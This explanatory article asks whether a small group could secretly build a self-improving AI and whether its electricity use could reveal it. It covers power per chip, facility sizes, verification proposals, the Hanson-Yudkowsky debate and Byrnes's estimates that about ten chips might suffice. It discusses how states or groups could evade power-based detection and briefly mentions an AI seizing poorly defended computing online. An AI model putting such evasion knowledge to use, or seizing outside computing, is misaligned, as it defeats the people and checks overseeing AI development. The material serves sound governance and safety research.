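# Secret development of a self-improving AI in a small private facility, and detection through electricity use

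## What would have to be hidden, and how computing becomes electricity

A self-improving AI does the research and engineering that make its successors more capable, with little or no human help. Developing one takes researchers, data and many computer chips, but not a conventional laboratory, so some people think a small, capable team could do it in an ordinary building without anyone outside noticing.

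Whether a few people could build a self-improving AI, and whether anyone would notice them doing it, both depend heavily on how much computing the project takes. A small group could afford a project that needs little computing, and its building would look like its neighbours. A large amount of computing requires a great deal of money and electricity. Somebody usually supplies and meters that electricity, which is why people are interested in power use as a way to find secret AI projects.

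### What the chips would be doing

Developers train an AI model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes how they start with a model whose internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) are blank or random, then repeatedly feed data through it, score its predictions and adjust the numbers. Training a large model uses many chips at once. Inference means running the finished model, to answer a question or to act as an agent that works through a task. A self-improving AI would need both, because it would use inference to write code and plan experiments, and every successor it designed would have to be trained.

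The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which set a hard ceiling on the computation in a single training run, at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. FLOP per second measures speed. A searcher has to distinguish the total from the speed, because a facility with a tenth of the chips can do the same computation in roughly ten times as long. How much computation self-improvement would need is disputed, and the amount falls as methods improve.

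Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from these paper specifications.

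### From chips to kilowatts

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. A customer's load is the power the customer draws at a given moment. Energy is power added up over time, measured in watt-hours, so a device drawing one kilowatt (1,000 watts) uses one kilowatt-hour every hour. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to *How much electricity does an American home use?* by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is an average load of about 1.2 kilowatts.

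For a given kind of chip and work, computing speed in FLOP per second rises with power in watts, and total computation in FLOP rises with energy in watt-hours. Someone could therefore roughly estimate how much a cluster computed in a month from its electricity bill, and how fast it was computing at any moment from its electrical load.

One H100, with its share of the surrounding server, draws about as much power as that average home. NVIDIA specifies a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its standard server with eight H100s, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, including the server's ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered an eight-H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The highest reading was about 8.4 kilowatts (1.05 per chip), even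 with the chips near full use. Newkirk and colleagues then combined measurements from the same laboratory with published data from larger groups of servers. They found that even demanding training work averaged no more than 76% of the rated maximum, or about 0.97 kilowatts per chip. Dividing a building's computing load by NVIDIA's per-chip maximum would therefore undercount the chips inside by about a quarter.

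Nearly all of this electricity leaves the machine as heat, as ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation, points out. A chip's resistance turns the current's energy into heat, and the answer the chip produces carries away practically no energy, unlike a motor's movement or a lamp's light. NVIDIA lists the heat output of its eight-chip server as 38,557 BTU per hour, or 11.3 kilowatts. That is slightly more than the maximum electrical input, so the figure presumably includes a margin for sizing the cooling. Someone trying to detect a facility can therefore expect that a building using a megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) for computing will have to get rid of about a megawatt of heat for as long as the chips run.

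Removing the heat takes more electricity. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the whole facility's electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. A facility with no overhead would score 1.0. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the operators it surveyed, and 1.36 when larger sites count for more. New, large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. With this overhead, the measured 0.97 kilowatts per H100 becomes about 1.3 kilowatts at a good new site and 1.5 at an average one. The usual rule of thumb, 1 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, is therefore probably a little low for a small facility in a converted building, where cooling tends to be less efficient.

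An estimate needs two further corrections. The first is for the rest of the site, because most product lists give the rated power of the bare chip. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice that. In a separate calculation for all AI chips sold through 2025, it used a factor of 2.5, taken from a data centre with Nvidia's newer GB200 servers. The second correction is for the age of the chips. An H100-equivalent is a measure of speed, and newer chips reach the same speed on less power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts this efficiency gain at roughly 40% a year, which halves the electricity needed for a given amount of computing in about two years.

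### A ladder of sizes

The table lists four facility sizes, measured in H100s. The loads for the three smaller sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the load for the largest comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Between the two largest sizes, the number of chips rises tenfold but the load rises thirteenfold, only because the two sources round differently. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip, and Scher and Thiergart allow about 1.3.

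| H100-equivalents | Load | American homes with the same average load | A customer of comparable size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 100 kW | 80 | a nursing home or a grocery store |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 800 | an enclosed shopping mall or a hospital |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 8,000 | a large hospital or university campus |
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | 105,000 | two-thirds of the first phase of a large chip factory |

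The comparisons for the two smaller sizes use American survey data for 2018. The average nursing home or assisted-living building used 788,000 kilowatt-hours that year, an average load of 90 kilowatts, according to the EIA's *Electricity consumption totals and conditional intensities by building activity subcategories, 2018*. A grocery store used about a million kilowatt-hours, an average of 114 kilowatts, according to figures published by KVIA, a Texas television station. The average enclosed mall in the EIA's table used 8.85 million kilowatt-hours, an average of almost exactly one megawatt. Hospitals averaged roughly 0.9 megawatts each, based on the totals in the EIA's *Health Care*.

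At 10 megawatts the building surveys are less help, because few single buildings use so much. Koopmanschap and Barten name large hospital and university campuses, paper mills and chemical plants as customers in that range. For the largest loads, *Reindustrialization, Decarbonization, and the Prospects for Demand Growth*, from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, describes a chip factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC plans in Arizona. The utility Arizona Public Service is upgrading its transmission lines to serve about 200 megawatts of demand from the first of the factory's six phases. A customer has to request that much power well in advance, so the utility's engineers know the address before the first machine starts, whereas a request for 100 kilowatts is no larger than a grocery store's.

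These comparisons all use yearly averages. A mall that averages a megawatt draws much more than that on a summer afternoon and much less at night, while a busy cluster with the same average stays near a megawatt around the clock. Some other customers also draw power this steadily.

### Finding a facility and checking one

Discussions of electricity as evidence often conflate two tasks that need different tools. The first is finding an undeclared facility, where the searcher has no address and every building on the grid is a candidate. The second is checking what a known facility is computing. In the literature on this task, the operator runs the computers, and the verifier is an outside party who wants to confirm the operator's claims about their use. The verifier knows where the computers are and usually knows how many chips there should be.

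Scher and Thiergart use separate names for searching for secret data centres through their electricity use and checking declared ones. "Power grid analysis" means looking for large loads, on the grid or on off-grid generators, that might belong to a secret data centre. "Power accounting" means comparing the power a declared data centre draws with what its declared chips should need, to see whether extra chips are running there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, makes the same distinction. For hidden sites, it proposes satellite and infrared images, documents from companies that supply data centres, and inspections of suspect buildings. For known sites, it suggests that power measurements might distinguish the development of AI from its everyday use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, covers only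 a known site. It examines how much extra computation an operator could hide from an auditor who has the power readings and knows the machines' declared capacity.

A result about one task rarely carries over to the other. For example, a sensor at the server's plug that could tell training from inference would help a verifier already in the room, but not a searcher who has only a utility's billing records for a whole city. False alarms also matter more in a search. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate (it wrongly flags one innocent case in a hundred) is decent for checking a single suspect building, but it would produce 10,000 false leads if run on a million customers.

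Detecting a secret project in a private building starts with finding the building. Only then can inspectors check whether its electrical load comes from AI or from something ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, sorted the measures in eight published proposals by purpose and found that most attention went to making sure monitored facilities comply with the rules, with less given to detecting hidden facilities and controlling who acquires new chips.

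### A state that cheats and a group that hides

Most of this literature is also about a government that has signed a treaty on AI and means to break it. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping to an agreement, and they assume a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Such a state can give orders to its own utilities. It may also have power plants that civilian grid operators can't see. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors, which produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. The state could also spread one training run over many sites. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, which they compare to some 5,500 American homes, and they judge that too little to reveal the site. They prefer to track the chips from the factory onwards.

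All of that is right for the case they study, but they briefly add that a focus on data centres may be enough in a less adversarial situation, such as domestic regulation. A private group in a country whose police and utilities could cooperate is much closer to that situation, even if the group is just as determined to stay hidden.

The largest difference between monitoring a state and monitoring a private group is who holds the electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation, which they consider a serious limit because a hostile state will not hand over its utilities' data. The limit is much less serious for a private group, because the utility is then a third party with no stake in the secret. It already has a meter on the property and wants its bill paid, and a court can order it to produce its records, though these cover only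 the electricity it sells.

Follow-up is also easier in the domestic setting. Police with a warrant can enter and search a building, whereas under a treaty a suspicious reading may lead to months of argument about whether foreign inspectors can enter. A domestic electricity record only has to justify a visit, perhaps together with other evidence, and does not have to prove that the building contains an AI project. The group also has no navy or state budget, and it buys its chips and power from companies that keep accounts.

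Other changes favour the group. Its facility would probably be small, using about as much electricity as a nursing home or a mall, whereas a state trying to match the leading AI companies would probably need far more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under monitoring because the parties to a treaty declare them on joining, so inspectors only have to search for the rest. Where the law doesn't require clusters to be registered, the police have no such declarations to start from, an undeclared facility may break no rule, and a judge may see little reason to open the records of thousands of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only technical feasibility, though they allow that legal and commercial obstacles may limit detection before technical ones do.

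## The view that a few people could do it unnoticed

People who think a small group could build a self-improving AI unnoticed usually start from an argument made in the 1960s by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, after which people would never need to invent anything else. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he considered it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument gives a reason to expect a chain of improvements, but it doesn't establish when the first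 machine would be built or how large it would be.

Someone searching for the first ultraintelligent machine with only Good's guesses about its size to go on would look for something too big for a basement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger but much cheaper to run or build for its size. On this account, the baby-level machine would be expensive, and the savings would come later, from its own designs.

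### A brain in a box in a basement

The small-team version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) summarizes the typical scenario of a decade or two ago, in which a few people build a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. This sudden rise is nicknamed "foom". The system would run on so little hardware that people called it a "brain in a box in a basement".

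Yudkowsky puts insight ahead of hardware because he thinks existing minds use their hardware very badly. Byrnes reports that Yudkowsky considers human brains comically inefficient, and human institutions even more so. If that is right, a better design could gain far more than a larger machine. In an exchange quoted in Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent thought at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995.

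These remarks describe how low the hardware requirement could ultimately go and are not forecasts. Yudkowsky guessed that human researchers would need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to the 1995 computer. Byrnes doubts that a 286 could ever be enough, because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold what a person knows. Still, if the ultimate requirement is anywhere near that low, a project mainly lacks ideas, which a thousand extra chips would not supply.

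Yudkowsky also had to explain why a small lead would grow. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that privately uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He then pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned for this kind of mutual improvement, but his team didn't come close to taking over anything.

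Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project had too little of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own work or changes its own structure. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster without changing the programmer's brain. An AI that improves its own design also improves the system doing the designing, so each gain could make the next one come sooner. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage, where winning once makes winning again more likely, together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in teams of people with tools.

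The two men debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. It did not address whether those first movers could start in a basement. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

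The compounding may also need more computing power than the basement holds. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defends it against other AIs. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* also describes an AI using enormous computing power to consider hundreds of alternative decision algorithms and better computing structures. If an AI took over outside computers, the building's electricity meter would record only the early stage, and most of the later load would fall on other people's data centres. All of this concerns a future machine of unspecified design, and neither man could point to a working system in 2008 or 2011.

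### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, restated the view in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025. By then AI progress came mostly from large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which companies train on human text in huge data centres. Byrnes does not think a few people could build a superintelligence that way. *Foom & Doom 1* assumes that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually find a very different method that is closer to how the brain learns and needs far less computing.

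Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as roughly 100 million copies of one repeating unit, forming a fairly uniform learning system that starts out almost blank. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome, which is small. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets using that same brain design, unmodified. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody yet understands, and that language models make up for lacking it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

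Byrnes argued that such a method could still be undiscovered despite the money at stake. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. A proof might be elegant, he argued, and still take a very long time to find. He also doubts that language models will find the method by themselves, because he expects them to remain ordinary research aids, like code editors and search engines.

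If the method is found, Byrnes expects very little research to separate the first version that impresses anyone from a superintelligence, which he defines as an AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, over two years at most. He compares this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

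A language model becomes useful early because it learns by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty lies in making it useful at all. He expects that once it could reach human level, a little more work and training time would take it past that level.

Self-improvement matters less in Byrnes's view than it did in Good's or Yudkowsky's. Byrnes expects AIs to become good at AI research at some point, but he argues that the critical part will be over by then, and that their help would only shorten an already short period. Someone searching for a facility where AIs spend months designing their successors might therefore be looking for a stage that barely happens.

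He also expects few outward signs. A team with such cheap computing would be under little pressure to find investors or sell a product, and its engineers would have more important work than preparing one for customers. The early research could even be public. Byrnes thinks the work leading to human-level AI is done by researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code, while almost everyone else watches language models. In his account, the project goes unnoticed mostly because nobody thinks it is important.

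### Could a gaming PC run it?

Byrnes takes his hardware estimate from his 2023 post on what it would take to run a human-level AI, which he defines as one that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He allows about three years after the method becomes widely known for people to make it efficient. He put the odds at 75% that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run such an AI at human speed, and at 85% that a gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

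He begins with the brain's computation. A synapse is a connection between two nerve cells, and a spike is the brief electrical pulse that one cell sends to another. A report by Joe Carlsmith, which Byrnes uses as his starting point, gives the brain 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and counts 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that crosses a synapse. Byrnes takes the low end for the number of synapses and for the FLOP per spike:

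10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second

The RTX 4090 reaches about 8.3 × 10^13, close to the top of that range. Using Carlsmith's high figures throughout would give 10^17, or roughly 1,200 such cards, so the result depends largely on which end of each range one accepts.

Byrnes thinks even 10^14 is generous. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly with far less work than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He argues that programmers who understood the brain's method could likewise write it directly for a chip, without simulating nerve cells. He allows a factor of about 100 for this and says he gives no justification for the number. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. One programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful imitation of a 1990 Nintendo console running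 in real time on a computer with a clock speed 1,000 times higher, though rougher imitations had run well on ordinary PCs in the 1990s.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were much less optimistic. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was that an AI at human parity would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second five years after the first demonstration. That is about 3,600 times the speed of the gaming card.

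### How much the brain remembers

The estimate is weaker on memory. A chip has to store the AI's knowledge and retrieve it quickly enough to use. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and if each stored even one byte, the total would be 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. Byrnes argues that the brain stores only about 10 gigabytes.

Byrnes bases this estimate on a comparison with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it stores about 100 times as much as a person does of the kinds of knowledge they have in common, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about one gigabyte. Byrnes thinks roughly a tenth of the cortex stores it, so he multiplies by ten to get 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough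 to go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times.

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected this part, raising his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He left his odds unchanged because he had already allowed for a wide margin. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AI near the new limit would no longer fit on the card without further compression, and reading all of it once would take a tenth of a second.

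Byrnes also conceded that he had blurred the difference between useful knowledge and the capacity needed to acquire it. A learning system may have to keep track of a huge number of ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence later supports one. He thinks a finished AI could mostly ignore these and work from a much smaller store. That answer applies more to running an AI than to training one, which is when the spare capacity is most needed.

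Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about brains and hardware, objects that if the brain's knowledge can be compressed into a small space, using it in that form will take much more computation. Byrnes reports that Cannell estimates training a human-level AI would take around 1,000 GPUs (the type of chip that includes the RTX 4090 and the H100), because of memory rather than computing speed. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection about running such an AI, arguing that a GPU can calculate far faster than it can fetch data, whereas a synapse stores information and computes with it in the same place. By this commenter's estimate, if each operation needs about one byte from memory, a model with 10^14 synapses would need 100 gaming cards. Another commenter, who works on AI chips, assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses and estimated that it would take about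 960 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100. When questioned, this second commenter agreed that an AI probably wouldn't need exactly that much memory, but still doubted that it would fit on a gaming card.

Byrnes replied that if the brain uses so many synapses to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but by his rough count it gets about ten times less. The first commenter redid the calculation and found the two about equal, within the uncertainty. Nobody can settle this until the method is known, because the memory an AI needs depends on how it works. Byrnes lists among his main doubts that he may be wrong about memory and that an AI could need 10 to 100 terabytes. His leading doubt is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

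The estimates look closer together as electrical loads. The table lists 0.5 to 1 kilowatt for a gaming card with its share of the computer and cooling, and about a kilowatt or slightly more for a data-centre chip.

| Estimate | Task | Hardware | Approximate load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | running | one gaming PC | under 1 kW |
| Byrnes, 2025 | training | about ten H100s | 10 to 13 kW |
| commenter on memory speed | running | 100 gaming cards | 50 to 100 kW |
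| chip engineer | running | about 960 A100s | about 1 MW |
| Cannell | training | about 1,000 GPUs | about 1 MW |

Every row in the table concerns a method that nobody has. If Byrnes is right, the facility would use no more electricity than about ten American homes, and a search of electricity records would almost certainly miss it. If his critics are right about memory, it would use as much as a shopping mall, which a utility would certainly meter but might not find unusual.

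### Training on ten chips

Somebody also has to train the AI, and with existing methods, training takes far more computation than use. Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use. The estimate is apparently based on language models. By contrast, the brain of a 20-year-old engineer has done only about 20 times as much computation since birth as it does in one year of work. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to resemble the engineer, though he says he can't really explain the gap between the two ratios.

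In 2025 Byrnes estimated that the new method would need 1,000 times less training computation than language models used in 2022. His reference was GPT-4, an OpenAI model trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The new method would therefore need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the lowest ceiling in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. One RTX 4090 at the speed above would need more than seven years. Ten H100 data-centre chips running at 10^15 FLOP per second each, which is near the peak for that generation, would need about three weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which he calls "all-but-impossible to track or govern", and thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could eventually do it.

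A commenter on the post used a larger figure for the computation in a human lifetime, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and estimated that it would cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and about $30,000 within five years. The ten chips would need most of a year to do that much computation. Under either figure, a small company could afford the computing, and the project's main obstacle would be the missing idea.

The same commenter raised what seems to be the most serious problem for a basement project. Early versions of a new method usually work badly, and people make up for that with more hardware. The commenter therefore expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another reader added that evolution found the brain's design in small steps, so partial versions of it should already be useful.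 Byrnes answers that a partial version would do nothing that language models can't already do, and so would attract neither attention nor money. If he is wrong about this, a large company would probably get there first, even if he is right about the hardware.

### Who holds the view now

Byrnes still holds this view. In July 2026 he added a note to the post, arguing that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from features that a brain-like AI would not share, such as reliance on data and computing. He calls his view unpopular and estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead continuously to superintelligence. Some readers were persuaded, including one who wrote that they had stopped thinking about other kinds of AI because the discussion concentrated so heavily on language models, and that they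 had the impression even MIRI now worried about language models. Cannell, who shares much of Byrnes's interest in the brain, concludes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a fast takeoff is possible but unlikely.

Byrnes isn't confident about the timing but tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years". The hardware already exists. By his count in January 2023, Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly to individuals with gaming PCs.

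### Work that needs little infrastructure

Lawyers have made a related claim that doesn't depend on a new method. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives four reasons why the way people develop AI would make it harder for governments to regulate than nuclear technology or mass-produced goods. The work may be discreet, because it requires little physical infrastructure. It may be diffuse, with dozens of people in widely separated places contributing to one project. It may be discrete, meaning that different people can design the components without consciously coordinating. And it may be opaque, because an outsider may not be able to detect harmful features in the result. Scherer worries that people could develop AI so secretly, or in so many places, that rules applying before any harm occurs would be unworkable.

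Scherer's account was a reasonable description of much AI work in 2016, and part of it still holds. People can write software and plan experiments from almost anywhere, but training a large language model takes thousands of chips, megawatts of power and a building to house the chips. His point about infrastructure is therefore the least accurate for current methods. The other features he described still make it hard to identify the people involved or judge what they have made.

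Scherer thought regulation should still be possible, partly because large corporations already had a large and growing role in AI development. He proposed a certification scheme in which makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay even if they had not been careless. This would give developers a reason to come forward, so the regulator would not have to find every project in advance. It would do little about a group that expects its AI to put it beyond the reach of a court, and Scherer warned that rules applied after the fact might fail where an AI poses a catastrophic risk.

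## The view that it takes an industrial effort that shows

Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, thinks a small team working alone would fall behind the rest of the world. Engelbart's team understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for people working together, but it still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson doubts that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped the team much. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools.

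After the 2011 debate, Hanson accepted that a small team could win if its AI found new insights into thinking in general faster than all the other teams combined. That would require powerful insights that nobody has yet found and that only a mind with a new design can use. Hanson thinks insights that powerful are very rare.

Hanson cites research on innovation, which finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements and that a broadly useful idea usually needs many small supporting ideas. He says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that no academic field advances in big jumps, judging by how often researchers cite each paper. Older AI researchers tend to see new designs as rearrangements of old ones. He wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". He therefore expected a superintelligence's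 abilities to come mostly from vast knowledge and computing power, with general improvements in design adding little.

Hanson also points out that the world economy's growth rate has made only three sudden, lasting jumps in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains spread more evenly than before. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

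Hanson was arguing about who would win, and he said little about whether anyone could hide a project. But if he is right, a competitive project would need a lot of computing and would need other firms for most of its knowledge and resources, and both needs would make it easier to notice.

### Yudkowsky's answer, and how the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence seems to come from a few major brain systems working together rather than from many small pieces. He compared this to the body having one heart instead of a hundred small ones. A human brain is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate our size, yet humans completely dominate chimpanzees, which suggested to him that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference. Hanson attributed human dominance to culture, because language let people accumulate small insights over generations and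 chimpanzees couldn't copy them.

At the end of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said he expected the decisive change to come from the first prototype that really works, running on a 2 GHz processor and testing which of its own mental processes work better. He did not expect it to come from a large industry in which small improvements leak from one organisation to another.

In 2023 a reader went through the roughly 700 pages of the debate and scored the predictions that events had since tested, asking whose followers would have been more surprised. Yudkowsky won two of the clear points. Hanson had thought Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand, was promising, while Yudkowsky had given it almost no chance. Yudkowsky had also expected programmers to build AI before anyone copied a human brain into a computer, though both men were so unsure about timing that this counted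 for little.

Hanson won three points in his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He had expected AI designs to become more alike, which would let one system use what another had learned and let an improvement to one help the others. Yudkowsky expected knowledge and improvements to stay mostly inside the system that produced them. By 2023 most leading systems used the same design, the transformer, and a better transformer would help with speech, text and images.

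Hanson's third point was for computing power, which matters most for detection. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. The current boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image classifier whose developers used graphics chips to train a much bigger network than they otherwise could have. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months over 13 years, growing by a factor of 350 million.

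The reader found two other questions too vague to score: how much an AI needs existing human knowledge, and whether progress comes from a few big ideas. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, as Yudkowsky would expect, but language models learn from a large part of everything people have written. Overall, the reader put Hanson a little ahead, based on a small sample.

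Other readers objected to the point about computing. One argued that if somebody had sent modern research papers back to 2008, people would have got pretty far with the hardware of the time. Nobody can test that, but the developers who succeeded used far more computing than Yudkowsky thought necessary. That is good evidence about how much computing it takes to discover a method, but weaker evidence about how much the method needs once somebody has published it.

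### How large the leading sites are

The largest AI data centre now in operation draws more power than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the data centre, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts as of November. The New Carlisle figure is for IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, and leaves out cooling. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

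New Carlisle took the lead in power only in October, when two more of its buildings probably came into use, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). The previous leader was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists it at 946 megawatts and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity than New Carlisle because its Nvidia chips do more work per watt than Amazon's.

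Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates costs at $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power, with about $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The table applies this rate to Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, and to a small facility.

| Facility | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
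| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about $31 billion |
| A small private facility | about 1 MW | about 1,000 | about $38 million |

The $38 million figure is rough, because a small buyer would probably pay more per chip than Amazon does, and a group that already had a building would avoid some of the construction cost. Still, a rich individual or a medium-sized company could afford $38 million, but not $38 billion. At the same rate, the ten chips Byrnes expects researchers to use would cost about $380,000.

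The leading sites are also growing quickly. The largest system in March 2025 was the first Colossus, with about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI tracks by planned size, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

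Projects of this size are conspicuous even during construction. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and Epoch AI followed the work through satellite and drone images and a filing to investors that listed the number of processors. But the owners of these projects weren't trying to hide them. Epoch AI finds many of its sites through company announcements and news reports, so its success is weak evidence of how easily it would find a site whose owner kept quiet.

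### Four properties, tried on a small building

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI through the computing it needs. Algorithms, training data and finished models are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing. Chips are physical objects, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at the same time. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make computing power easier to govern:

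- Detectability: large-scale AI needs big buildings, thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.
- Excludability: whoever holds the chips can stop other people from using them.
- Quantifiability: an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- Supply chain concentration: very few companies can make the chips.

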